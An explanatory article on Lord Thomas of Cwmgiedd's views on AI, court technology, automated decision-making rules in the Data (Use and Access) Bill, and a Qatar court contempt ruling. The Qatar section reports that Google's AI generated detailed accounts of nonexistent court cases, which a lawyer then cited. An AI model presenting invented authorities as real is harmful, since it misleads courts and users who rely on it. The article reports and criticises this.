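# Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd on AI, judicial decisions and the rule of law

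## Digital courts and the prediction of cases: his views as Lord Chief Justice and in Wales, 2013 to 2019

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd is a Welsh judge who served as Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales from October 2013 to October 2017. He has spoken about technology, and later about artificial intelligence (AI), from four positions. As Lord Chief Justice he helped run a programme to computerise the courts. Between 2017 and 2019 he chaired the Commission on Justice in Wales, an independent inquiry for the Welsh Government. He is a member of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, though the law barred him from sitting there while he was a serving judge. He is also President of the Civil and Commercial Court of the Qatar Financial Centre (the QFC Court, or Qatar International Court), which hears commercial disputes in Doha. His remarks from 2014 to 2019 mostly concern court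 equipment and the market for lawyers. In 2024 he argued in the Lords for human intervention and reasons in automated decisions, and he later joined the debate of 2025 and 2026 on AI in judging.

### The office, and why courts give reasons

The Lord Chief Justice heads the judges of England and Wales, speaks for them to Parliament and ministers, oversees their training and deployment, and sits on important appeals. The Lord Chief Justice also helps run the courts as an organisation, which is why Thomas lectured on filing systems. As Thomas (2014) explained in *IT for the Courts*, an agreement of April 2008 put the court service under the joint governance of the Lord Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister.

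Courts in England and Wales use the common law, in which judges develop much of the law case by case and later courts follow the principles set by higher courts. This works only if judges explain their decisions. A reasoned judgment sets out the facts the judge found, the law applied and why one side won. The loser can look for mistakes in it and appeal, lawyers in the next dispute can work out which principle binds them, and outsiders can check that the judge decided by law and not by whim or favour. Such scrutiny is a large part of the rule of law, the principle that known laws bind people and governments alike, and that independent courts apply those laws and give their reasons in public.

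Thomas's Commission on Justice in Wales later took its account of the rule of law from Lord Bingham, a former Lord Chief Justice. Two of the principles listed in its report, *Justice in Wales for the People of Wales* (2019), bear on AI, although the commission did not make the connection there. One is that the law should be as clear and predictable as possible, which would also make it easier to forecast. The other is that courts should settle questions of legal right by applying the law, not by exercising discretion, and a forecast does not apply the law.

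AI can play three different roles in a court case. It can help a judge or lawyer with a task, such as finding a document or summarising the evidence, while a person decides the case. It can predict from past cases how a court is likely to decide a new one. Or it can decide the case itself.

Changing one word can turn a request for a decision into a request for a prediction. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how far argument sways AI models, researchers gave a model the facts of a case, a summary of the legal issue and arguments for both sides. They then asked how an American, English or Irish court "should decide". That is the question a judge answers, although the model's answer in an experiment binds nobody. Asking how the court *would* decide would have been asking for a prediction.

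### The 2014 lecture: computers as court equipment

Thomas gave *IT for the Courts* on 20 May 2014 as the annual lecture of the Society for Computers and Law. He was introduced by the Society's president, Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of legal work (SCL, 2014). Thomas told the audience that Susskind was also IT adviser to the Lord Chief Justice.

He could choose the subject because the government had agreed two months earlier to pay for new systems. The case for them was that court staff typed the same information into one system after another and kept diaries by hand. Papers filed on time still failed to reach the hearing, even in the Court of Appeal. Thomas had met a judge who took time away from sitting in court to put committee papers in order because nobody else was there to do it.

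He wanted people to be able to start a case and deal with the court online. He also wanted electronic files, an electronic diary and a system for tracking each case, with common systems across the criminal, civil and family courts and the tribunals. Lawyers might appear at preliminary hearings by internet video from their offices, and he thought the courts should look at holding parts of some civil trials that way.

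Much of the lecture recounted past failures, which explain his caution about promises. Lord Woolf, whose reports reshaped civil procedure in the 1990s, had assumed that new computers would arrive with his reforms, but the reforms began in April 1999 without them. The date for the electronic case file slipped from 1999 to 2000 and then to 2002, and by 2001 officials were planning only to begin introducing it in 2004. Planners put the cost of a later, wider programme at £640 million, but the Treasury's spending review in July 2002 set aside no money specifically for it. Thomas drew nine lessons from this history, among them the need for secure funding, a real share for judges in decisions, and realism about what the programme could deliver.

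Everything he proposed was meant to help judges, staff and the parties. He described computers for storing and sending information and for scheduling, and did not mention AI. That omission is not evidence of a view on machine judging. Beyond equipment, he wanted the courts to redesign their procedures around the technology instead of adding it to old procedures. He also said that hearings open to all are the hallmark of the justice system, and that neglecting this fact had led to needless spending on security.

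### The forecast of 2016

In *Legal Wales*, Thomas (2016) mentioned AI in only one sentence. He gave the speech on 7 October 2016 at a conference hosted by Bangor University's law school, and spent most of it on Welsh legislation, court reform and the shortage of senior judges who lived and had practised in Wales. In his remarks on the legal profession, he said that once better statistical information exists, AI that uses it will forecast results more accurately than "the most learned Queen's Counsel". Queen's Counsel (now King's Counsel) are senior barristers, and an opinion on the likely result of a case is one of the main things clients buy from them.

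Two press reports weakened or omitted Thomas's condition in their opening lines. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Chief Justice anticipates AI predictions of case outcomes* reported that AI would "soon" overtake senior barristers, whereas Thomas had said it would do so "as soon as" better statistics were available. Legal Futures' *Lord Chief Justice looks ahead to AI predicting case outcomes* left out the condition. Both articles quoted his full sentence further down.

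Thomas was also more careful about this forecast than about another in the same passage. He thought it "probably correct", and said it "may be the case" that clients would split legal work into pieces and source each piece separately. He had "absolutely no doubt" that the law would change as medicine had, where large numbers of well-qualified nurses and paramedics, backed by technology, had changed how patients get care. He was therefore surest about a change in which people do legal work, with people still doing it.

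Thomas's warning to Welsh lawyers was about trade. At his request, Susskind had come to Cardiff in November 2015 to tell the profession what was happening worldwide. Less than a year later, Thomas judged that change was coming faster than either of them had expected. He saw law as an industry in which New York, Delaware and Singapore were among the competitors, and firms in other British cities were already moving into the new market. He thought Wales had two to three years to act, and he wanted a high-level body that would state at the outset what it would do in its first 12 months and then carry it out.

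### What the forecast needs and what it leaves out

Thomas did not say what "better statistical information" would consist of. A program that estimates the result of a new case needs, at least, records of many comparable cases that show what each was about, what the evidence was and who won. In 2014 he had complained that, outside the Commercial Court, the only way to gather meaningful information about the nature of cases was by hand, which was slow and unreliable. The single IT system for civil, family and tribunal work that he described at Bangor might have supplied the missing information, though he did not make that link.

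Three years later, basic figures for Wales were still poor, and the Commission on Justice in Wales struggled to get them separately from England's. It asked the courts service how many appeals from Welsh courts the Court of Appeal's civil division could have heard in Wales in the previous year, had it sat there, and the service could not answer. If officials could not count the cases, they were still some way from supplying the detail needed for forecasts.

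Suppose, though, that the data existed and the software was excellent. In an invented case, a builder sues a homeowner for £40,000 for building an extension. The homeowner refuses to pay because the roof leaks, and the builder replies that they agreed on site to use a cheaper material. A program compares the claim with 1,000 earlier disputes of the same kind, finds that builders won 700 of them and gives this builder a 70 per cent chance of winning. Suppose also that the figure is sound, so that builders win 70 of every 100 claims the program scores this way. The builder's lawyer can then use it to value the claim. If the builder will get either the whole sum or nothing, and ignoring legal costs, the claim is worth 0.7 × £40,000, or £28,000, so an offer of £30,000 looks worth taking.

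The judge, by contrast, has to decide whether the conversation on site took place and whether the contract let the parties change the materials by word of mouth. The judge hears both people, believes one of them and explains why, then reads the clause and gives it a meaning. The result follows from those decisions, and if the judge misread the clause, the loser can challenge that paragraph in an appeal court. Nobody can appeal against the figure of 70 per cent in the same way, because it describes 1,000 other disputes. An appeal court could check the program's arithmetic, but it would have no finding about the conversation and no reading of the clause to review.

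Using the forecast to decide cases makes things worse. If the court found for whichever side was more likely to win, all 100 builders would win, including the 30 who would have lost before a judge. A more accurate program would reduce that number. But even at 99 per cent, the one homeowner in 100 who should have won would have no reasoning to challenge. The program was also trained on judgments that people reached on evidence and law. If forecasts replaced those judgments, it would soon have little to train on except its own past output.

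Thomas did not go into any of this at Bangor. He presented prediction as a change in the business of lawyers and did not suggest that AI should decide cases.

He cited no study for his claim about prediction. A fair test would give the same papers to the software and to senior barristers before the hearing, ask each for a probability, and score the forecasts after judgment. A common score is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. If a barrister gives the claimant a 90 per cent chance and the program gives 70, and the claimant wins, the barrister scores 0.01 and the program 0.09. If the claimant loses, the barrister's greater confidence gives the worse score, 0.81 against 0.49. Average scores over a few hundred cases would show whether the barristers or the software forecast better.

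Computer scientists call outcome prediction "legal judgment prediction", and *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?* (2025) examines it for the kind of AI used in chatbots. Thomas's claim compared machines with barristers, so high accuracy on decided cases would not be enough to confirm it. Barristers would have to take the same test. The test material also matters, because a program that takes the facts from a published judgment gets them as the judge chose to present them after reaching a decision, an advantage no barrister advising before trial has.

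### After the bench: the 2017 lecture and the commission

Four weeks after he retired as Lord Chief Justice, and before his commission had begun work, Thomas (2017) set out what he called his personal views in *The Past and the Future of Law in Wales*. He wrote that the digital revolution and AI were having, and would have, a "profound effect" on both the profession and the courts. At Bangor he had linked AI only to the profession. He did not say what the effect on the courts would be, so it is unclear whether he meant that AI would help judges, predict outcomes or decide cases. He added that markets built on AI would need common principles, or at least a shared understanding of the basic ones, and that work towards this had started in the EU, the United States and China. He thought many Welsh practitioners had grasped neither the scale of the change nor how fast it might happen.

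The Commission on Justice in Wales published a unanimous report in October 2019. Thomas shares responsibility for the text, but the report does not show which sentences were his. The commission judged that AI was at an early stage in the legal sector and changing quickly. It expected AI to make legal tasks more efficient, but saw a danger that the design of algorithms would introduce "systematic bias into decision making". It wanted lawyers to have the skills both to use AI and to challenge it when necessary. The passage does not specify whether the decisions were those of courts or of others. Either way, Thomas had not raised this concern about fairness in his one sentence on AI at Bangor.

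The commission wrote about technology mainly in terms of skills and investment, much as he had in 2016. Quoting a consultants' review, it reported that the adoption of technology "barely exists" in private practice in Wales. The Welsh Government had received draft reports in July 2015 and June 2016 on setting up a centre for legal innovation and had acted on neither, which the commission called a significant missed opportunity. Susskind told it that the UK had embarrassingly few centres for legal technology. Swansea University had one, which taught law students to code, but the commission thought too few people used it. The commission recommended that all law students and the professions across Wales learn "law tech", and that the government strongly support investment, especially in rural and post-industrial areas.

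The commission was concerned about whether people with a case to bring could reach a court at all. Court closures had left many people in rural Wales with long journeys to hearings, and few used the remote links that might have spared them the trip. The commission's members had taken much of their own evidence by video and found that it worked well when the equipment and connection were reliable. They recommended that digital court services be accessible throughout Wales, with free help for anyone who needed it, and that each service launch in Welsh and English on the same day.

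## Automated decisions, human intervention and reasons: his case in the House of Lords, 2024

Five years after his commission warned about biased algorithms, Thomas spoke in his own name about automated decisions, in the House of Lords, on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Bill rewrote the law on automated decision-making, where a computer reaches a decision about a person with little or no human involvement. Thomas wanted people to be able to have a human intervene in such a decision and to learn the reasons for it. He was speaking about decisions by companies and public bodies and did not discuss machines deciding court cases, so applying his words to judges is an inference.

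### What Article 22 protected and what clause 80 changed

Article 22 was part of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. It gave people a right not to face a significant decision that a computer had made alone. A decision was significant if it changed a person's legal position or affected them about as seriously. The legal charity Public Law Project listed three exceptions in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*: the person had given explicit consent, the decision was necessary for a contract, or a law containing suitable safeguards authorised it. Even under an exception, the person could generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

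Clause 80 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The general restriction remained mainly for "special category" data, which includes health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Organisations could fully automate most other decisions as long as they had safeguards in place.

In an invented case, a bank's software refuses a woman a £5,000 loan. The software uses only income and rejects anyone earning less than £2,000 a month. She earns £2,600, but the software recorded £1,500 because it left out her second job.

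Under the old law, the bank needed one of the three exceptions to decide without a member of staff taking a real part. It would probably have relied on the contract exception, which required it to show that automation was necessary. That is open to argument when a clerk could have checked her payslips. Under clause 80, the bank needs no exception because income is not special category data. The software can refuse her, but the bank must then let her find out about the decision, object to it and ask for a person to intervene.

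She may therefore end up speaking to a person under either law, but clause 80 removed the bank's need to justify leaving people out of the decision in the first place. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI concerns punctuate UK data bill debate*, the Labour peer Lord Davies of Brixton objected to this, saying the bill made individuals enforce their rights when companies should have to show why automation was permissible.

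A decision can still be automated even if a clerk clicks "confirm". In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which Public Law Project cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that an outside agency's credit score could itself amount to a solely automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily enough.

### Human intervention and reasons

Thomas spoke on 19 November 2024 at the second reading of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the debate on its general purpose. His speech appears in *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2024) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes the parliamentary record. He spent most of it on small businesses and on sending data abroad, and came to automated decisions last. He said examining them with the greatest care was "of fundamental importance", and that the law had to provide "some right to a human intervention" and, "equally importantly", make sure the person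 affected understood why the decision had been made. A decision from an individual, he said, normally comes with "an understanding of the human, plus reasons".

He did not explain the first half of that phrase. He may have meant that people can judge how another person thinks, or that a human decision-maker understands the person in front of them.

The woman refused a loan needs both the human intervention and the reasons that Lord Thomas asked for. Without reasons, she does not know that her second job is missing and may spend the review arguing about her credit history. Reasons alone would show her the mistake, but she could not get it corrected unless someone had the power to change the result.

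Thomas's comparison is more convincing for judges, who have to give reasoned judgments, than for the organisations this bill covered, such as banks and employers, which often turn people down without saying why. Lord Lucas, a Conservative peer, made this point about employers on 16 December (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024*, 2024). He said his daughter's friends were getting hundreds of unexplained job rejections. Firms had no time to write to everyone, he argued, but a machine did, and with a good one the reasons would be available. He proposed that organisations should have to pass on the system's reasoning.

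That supports Thomas's demand for reasons but weakens his contrast between people and machines. Lucas may have been too confident, though. A bank can easily state a £2,000 income rule, but software that has learned its own patterns from thousands of past loans may produce a plausible explanation that does not match its calculation.

### Amendment 113 and the weakening of Article 22

The bill then went to Grand Committee, where peers examine a bill in detail but do not vote. Members often withdraw an amendment there after hearing the minister's answer, so withdrawal does not mean they have changed their minds.

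*Data (Use and Access) Bill Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (UK Parliament, 2024) includes Thomas's Amendment 113, which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones also signed. Clause 80 restricted significant automated decisions that used special category data. Thomas wanted the restriction to cover all personal data, including income and postcodes. A bank would again have needed a legal ground before its software alone could refuse a loan.

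The note attached to the amendment overstates its effect by describing it as applying the provision "generally to all automated processing". The restriction would still have covered only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a music service, for example, could have continued to choose songs for its listeners automatically.

In another respect the wording was stricter than the old law. Article 22 had allowed a decision on income data to be automated if a contract made it necessary. Clause 80's contract condition, written for sensitive data, also required a substantial public interest, and Amendment 113 did not change that requirement. Read literally, the amendment would have left the bank with little to rely on except the woman's explicit consent. This was probably an unintended result of the amendment's brevity, since Thomas told the committee he wanted to "retain"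 the broader use of human intervention.

He made that remark on 16 December, in a speech of a few sentences. He said that the "retrograde step of watering down Article 22 is to be deplored", and thanked Clement-Jones for proposing to remove clause 80. He could see no justification for the change when it was so uncertain what AI would make possible. He wanted human intervention "where it is important" rather than in every automated decision.

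The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, did not answer him directly. She took Amendment 113 together with Amendment 114, which would have extended the safeguards from "solely" to "predominantly" automated decisions. She said that predominantly automated decisions already include meaningful human involvement and need no extra protection. This answered Amendment 114, but not Thomas's request that a decision made by a computer alone should face the same restriction whether it used a person's income or their medical history.

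According to Public Law Project, the government accepted in its impact assessment that full automation could lead to discrimination, and relied on the continued protection of special category data to reduce the risk. The charity replied that ordinary data can stand in for sensitive data, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. In 2020 an algorithm lowered the A-level results of poorer students in England without using any sensitive data. In the Netherlands a system called SyRI, which drew on data such as water bills, led officials to visit the homes of innocent migrants and accuse them of welfare fraud. These cases show that excluding sensitive data does not prevent serious harm, which supports Thomas's wider restriction.

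Thomas linked human intervention to public trust, and the crossbench peer Viscount Colville gave the committee an example. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model on applications for loans that support people until their first benefit payment. The department's own analysis found that the model was more likely to wrongly refer some groups than others, with differences by age, marital status, disability and other characteristics. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, but Colville complained that it had published too little for outsiders to check.

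Thomas did not say what a person must do for intervention to count. Other peers tried to define it, and one amendment required the reviewer to have competence, training, authority to change the decision and an understanding of the data. Colville described a Dutch case in which Uber had dismissed drivers after a machine flagged them for suspected fraud, and the court found the human role little more than symbolic. Jones agreed that reviewers should be competent and able to correct a wrong result, but preferred to leave the details to the regulator's guidance. Thomas did not move Amendment 113, and the committee agreed to clause 80 unchanged.

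### Amendment 87: human rights duties for private companies

Amendment 87 was broader, covering any handling of personal data by a private body, automated or not. Such a body would have had to respect the European Convention on Human Rights as if it were a public authority, and anyone whose rights it infringed could have sued it. According to the attached note, Amendment 87 was a "probing amendment", which is a way of getting the government to explain its position.

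Thomas introduced it on 10 December 2024 with some history. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights had protected people against misuse of their data by companies as well as the state. The UK dropped the charter when it left the EU but kept much of the related law. An Act of 2023 removed most of the general principles behind that law, and regulations then redefined the "fundamental rights" mentioned in the UK GDPR as the rights in the Human Rights Act, which mostly binds public authorities. In its memorandum on the bill, the government accepted that data processing by a private body would "not usually engage convention rights".

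In the loan example, the woman cannot normally sue a private bank under the Human Rights Act. Amendment 87 would have let her do so if the bank's use of her data breached a Convention right, such as respect for private life. The amendment alone would not have entitled her to reasons or a human reviewer.

Thomas was also thinking about trade. Personal data flows freely from the EU to the UK because the EU has decided that UK law protects it adequately, and the EU was due to reassess that decision in June 2025. He thought the government should check UK law for problems before then.

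Jones replied that the courts must interpret data protection law compatibly with Convention rights, whoever handles the data. She accepted that people generally could not sue a private body for breaching the Convention, but said they could sue it for breaching the data protection laws that give effect to those rights. This answers the fear that people would have no remedy. Thomas said he would study her reply, but it did not seem right to him that someone with a fundamental right should have to fall back on "a second stage of rights". He withdrew the amendment.

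### Law that people can understand

Amendment 87 was also meant to rest the bill on rights that ordinary people recognise. The version before the committee had 138 clauses and 16 schedules. Thomas called the legislation "ghastly" and said that not even the experts who drafted it could think an ordinary person would understand it. At second reading he had said that lawyers had become "far too expensive", so small firms needed rules they could follow without hiring a lawyer. Where that was impossible, the government and regulators should explain the position clearly. His own Amendment 113 is also hard to follow, because its operative text is an instruction to leave out the words between "on" and "may" on page 94.

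He thought people would trust the system only if somebody explained it in simple principles. On 16 December he challenged the government's lawyers to draft a first clause beginning "The principles that underpin the Bill are as follows", and to have the courts interpret the rest of the Bill in line with those principles. He did not offer a list of principles himself. Six days earlier he had called for "radical new thinking" about legislation and promised to explore it when the committee reached automated decisions, but he did not return to it in his short speech on clause 80.

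Thomas also distrusted detail because rules written in hard terms can quickly go out of date. He gave the EU's AI Act as an example while discussing data transfers to the United States. The Conservative peer Viscount Camrose similarly argued that principles hardly change, even though technology moves fast. He proposed writing five such principles into clause 80, including fairness, transparency and a means of challenging decisions.

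Broad principles would not give a bank enough certainty by themselves. If the first clause had said that people are entitled to understand significant decisions about them, the bank would surely have had to tell the woman that her income was the problem. It is less clear whether it would have had to disclose the £2,000 threshold or the £1,500 it had recorded for her, and only the second figure would reveal the mistake. A court could settle the matter, but somebody would have to pay for the case, and Thomas himself thought lawyers cost too much. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, raised the same difficulty about the government's plan to judge human involvement case by case, because an organisation might find out only later that it had judged wrongly.

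Thomas, however, would have kept the detailed rules. His first clause would have guided the courts in reading them, and regulators could still have published practical guidance. That combination is workable. It would also leave judges mostly responsible for updating the law, whereas clause 80 let ministers decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Jones defended those powers as a way to keep up with technology. Thomas did not comment on them, but he had said in his remarks on American data that he disliked broad ministerial powers, though there might be a case for them there. He had also asked how ministers would answer to Parliament for using them.

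### The government's case and the final Act

Jones argued that the bill would remove barriers to the responsible use of automation while requiring "stringent safeguards". This argument has some merit, and Public Law Project itself accepts that automated decisions can be quicker, cheaper and more consistent. Many people who want a small loan would probably prefer an instant answer, with a person available if it goes wrong, to waiting for a clerk. But the safeguards depend on people using them, and applicants who do not know that software turned them down, or why, are unlikely to ask for a review.

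The bill returned to the full House for its report stage in January 2025. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2025) shows Thomas supporting Clement-Jones's Amendment 37, which would have made the government assess the bill's effect on the EU's data decision. His support shows he was still concerned about data transfers, but it adds nothing to his argument on algorithms. Nobody put forward Amendment 87 or Amendment 113 again. UK Parliament's *Lords tidies up Data (Use and Access) Bill* records that peers also voted against requiring AI used in automated decisions to have regard to principles like Camrose's.

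Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* kept the structure that Thomas had opposed. An organisation that makes significant decisions by computer alone must have measures to inform people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act therefore provides a right to human intervention, which Thomas had sought, but only after the decision and only for people who ask for it.

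Lord Thomas got less on reasons. The Act requires "information about decisions" but does not expressly require an explanation of why a particular applicant failed. Public Law Project had warned about that gap while the bill was before Parliament. Jones had told the Lords that each person would receive their own notification, and that the UK GDPR already required meaningful information about the logic involved. A general account of how a bank scores applicants might meet the UK GDPR requirement without telling the woman that her second job was missing.

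The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The data protection regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on 31 March. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026), the ICO described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Thomas had objected to the same change in stronger language.

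Some organisations do not realise that the rules apply to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions. These employers did not realise they were doing so, or know what safeguards they owed applicants. Thomas had feared this kind of confusion, but 30 employers are too few to show how common it is.

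The Information Commission, which replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that in October the regulator was still collecting evidence about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for the code. The Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", nine months after the law took effect.

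## Fake cases and lawyers' duties: his judgment and court rules in Qatar, 2025 and 2026

On 12 November 2025, Thomas gave a judgment involving AI in the QFC Court. A lawyer had cited two court decisions that do not exist. Thomas found him in contempt of court, which is punishable conduct that obstructs or misleads a court, but did not fine or name him. Eight weeks later, Thomas and Sir William Blair signed a practice direction on AI, which sets procedural rules for people who appear before the court.

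### The request for more time

Thomas (2025) recorded the events in *Jonathan David Sheppard v Jillion LLC* almost hour by hour. Sheppard, acting without a lawyer, had brought a claim about his employment with Jillion. At 13:29 on 29 September 2025, a lawyer practising in Dubai emailed the court to ask for more time to file Jillion's defence, because the company's head was in hospital. He cited three procedural rules and two earlier QFC decisions. *Al Khor International School v Gulf Contracting Co.* supposedly showed that the court extended deadlines in exceptional circumstances, and *Doha Bank v KPMG* that fairness overrode rigid deadlines. Later that afternoon he cited *Doha Bank* again to argue that the court should interpret its jurisdiction narrowly.

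Sheppard could not find *Doha Bank*. At 06:01 the next morning he asked the court to make the other side provide the case's neutral citation, the reference number a court gives to each judgment. The Registry, the court's administrative office, ordered the lawyer to produce both cases by four o'clock. A few minutes earlier, the lawyer had sent in a revised submission that relied on them again.

The lawyer replied at 10:03 that he was "unable to access judgement copies" on the court's website, and asked the court to disregard the cases. The Registry told him to produce them or explain in a signed witness statement how he had come across them. In the statement he apologised and blamed copy-and-paste errors, secondary sources and incomplete databases. The Registry asked again on 1 October, and he sent screenshots of a Google search. He now said the cases came from a first email sent by the head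 of Jillion, a friend he had been helping late at night from India. But the application of 29 September listed the lawyer as counsel.

*AI, Advocacy and Contempt*, by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, reports that the screenshots showed Google's AI had generated a detailed but invented account of *Doha Bank*, and a statement that the full text of *Al Khor* was missing from legal databases because of its "confidential nature". The firm thought this should have alerted any qualified lawyer. The explanation was certainly implausible for this court, which is young, has not made very many decisions, and publishes them all on a free, searchable website.

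The lawyer may not have meant to use AI. In *The Curious Case Of Fake Cases* (2025), the Qatari firm Sultan Al-Abdulla & Partners thought the tool was probably Google's default AI function. Search engines can now show people AI answers they didn't ask for.

### From recklessness to contempt

Carelessness alone is not contempt in the QFC Court. Article 35.2 of its rules applies to a person who, without reasonable excuse, does something "intended to obstruct the Court", which can include giving it false or misleading information. For the meaning of intention, Thomas referred to *Stephen Ferris v Sanguine Investment Managers LLC* (Al-Marzouqi, 2024), an earlier QFC decision about a company and its director who had ignored orders to pay a debt. That decision drew on English cases about false statements. The person must have made a false statement, intended it to deceive the court, and intended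 to interfere with the administration of justice.

Thomas found it difficult to see how any lawyer could doubt, by the second half of 2025, that a case supplied by AI needed checking. He considered it "ordinarily" reckless to cite such a case unchecked, because the lawyer did not care whether it existed. This lawyer, however, had also told the Registry that he could not access the judgments, and he admitted only after two more demands that they came from Google. Thomas concluded that the lawyer had acted intentionally and had no reasonable excuse.

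Charles Russell Speechlys summarised the first part of this reasoning as "recklessness as intent", which suggests that failing to check is enough for contempt. QICDRC (2026), the centre to which the court belongs, gave a narrower account, announcing that the lawyer had shown "a lack of transparency intended to mislead the Court". This account fits the judgment better, because Thomas said that contempt required intention and then relied on the lawyer's answers to the Registry.

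Even so, Thomas did not apply the *Ferris* test element by element or identify which statement was meant to deceive. The lawyer's email implied that the cases were real and would turn up later, although he could have argued that his first answer was literally true, since nobody can download a judgment that does not exist. If that implication was the deception, a lawyer who cites a fake case but admits it when first asked may not be in contempt, although the court could still find other ways to punish the failure to check.

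### The comparison with New York and London

Thomas compared the case with two better-known ones. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research and cited fake cases it had generated. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he criticised the lawyers for not checking its output and for standing by the fake cases after the court had questioned them. The Dubai lawyer's answers to the court had also made matters worse. Thomas quoted Castel's list of the harms that fake cases cause, from the opponent's wasted money to the risk that someone will later defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt that it is genuine. That last harm would damage the rule of law, because people cannot rely on a reasoned judgment if they are unsure a judge wrote it.

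The London judgment, Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v Haringey*, dealt with two cases that judges had referred to the High Court. Dame Victoria Sharp, head of the court's King's Bench Division, held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's research. Thomas quoted this passage and Sharp's demand that heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators take practical measures to make lawyers comply.

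Sharp also explained that under English law, a lawyer who cites false material is in contempt only if they know it is false or have no honest belief that it is true. Negligence is not enough. Thomas's recklessness standard is close to this test, because someone who does not care whether a case exists has no honest belief that it does.

A lawyer who sincerely trusts bad research is harder to classify. In one of the London cases, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research, some of it done with AI, in a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and another company. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to nonexistent cases, one of them attributed to the judge who was dealing with the claim. Sharp accepted that the solicitor had not realised the cases were fake, and did not consider his conduct contempt. Thomas's word "ordinarily" allows an exception for such a lawyer in Doha,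 but a narrow one, because he thought every lawyer should by then have known to check.

### A finding without a penalty

The rules allowed Thomas to fine the lawyer, refer him to a state authority or make any other order that justice required. Al-Marzouqi had ordered the company and the director in *Ferris* to pay 25,000 Qatari riyals each. Thomas decided that the apology and the publication of the judgment were a sufficient penalty and would deter others.

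Thomas kept the lawyer anonymous "not without very considerable hesitation". The lawyer had pleaded that any adverse finding would do disproportionate and irreversible harm to his career. Thomas made the finding anyway, but accepted that naming the lawyer would be too harsh because of the nature and size of the legal profession in the Gulf states and because this was the court's first case of the kind. Anyone who reveals the lawyer's identity is also in contempt.

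In London, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases, and she and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay £2,000 towards the other side's costs. Sharp named her and the solicitors in both London cases and referred them to their regulators, whereas the Dubai lawyer was found in contempt but neither named nor referred. Sharp found none of the London lawyers in contempt. She held that the threshold for contempt proceedings against the barrister was met but did not start them, partly because the barrister was so inexperienced.

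Sharp also wrote that public criticism alone was unlikely to be a sufficient response, "save in exceptional circumstances". Thomas did not quote that sentence, and an anonymous judgment is milder than public criticism. His strongest justification was that nobody had cited fake cases to the QFC Court before, but he could use it only once. His point about the Gulf profession being small has no such limit, because the next lawyer who cites a fake case can make the same plea.

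A court elsewhere in the Gulf was tougher. Outer Temple, the chambers of the barrister who won the application, reported in *Sajid Suleman successful in landmark ADGM AI case* that the Abu Dhabi Global Market court had found a law firm's unchecked AI research reckless and ordered the firm to pay costs. According to Bar & Bench's *Abu Dhabi court slaps ₹63 lakh costs on law firm*, the sum was more than 6.3 million rupees, and the firm's name is public. The judge there could sanction recklessness as a breach of the rules of conduct, without having to find that the firm intended to obstruct the court. But a firm can usually survive being named more easily than one lawyer can, so the ruling does not prove that Thomas was wrong about anonymity.

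### The practice direction of January 2026

Thomas published a draft practice direction with his judgment, and the final version followed on 6 January 2026. The QFC Court's *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also applies to the QFC's Regulatory Tribunal, whose chairman, Blair, signed it with Thomas. The wording is therefore joint, except for one statement from Thomas's own judgment, that AI "is to be welcomed in litigation" for its potential to cut costs and make litigation more effective. The direction binds litigants and their lawyers and has no rules for judges' use of AI.

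People who use AI remain responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. They must check every citation against a primary source or a recognised legal database, and the court will disregard submissions that contain fictitious cases or legislation. Thomas and Blair also warned that AI tools mix up jurisdictions and may bring in irrelevant foreign law. That is a particular danger in courts like this one. Outer Temple made the same point about the financial courts of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, which combine the common law with their own rules.

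Users must keep confidential or privileged material out of AI tools unless the platform is private and secure. Under this rule, Jillion's lawyer could not have pasted the company's employment records into a public chatbot to get a summary. The QFC Court's *Practice Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Thomas and Blair signed on the same day, advises people to turn off chat histories and use encryption for sensitive work.

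The same duties apply to people without lawyers. Australian courts disagree about whether that is fair. Hearsay (2025), a journal for barristers, reported that in Queensland non-lawyers need only try to make their references accurate, while New South Wales holds them to the same duties as lawyers. The stricter approach is easier to defend in the QFC Court because anyone can check the court's case law for free, as Sheppard did without a lawyer.

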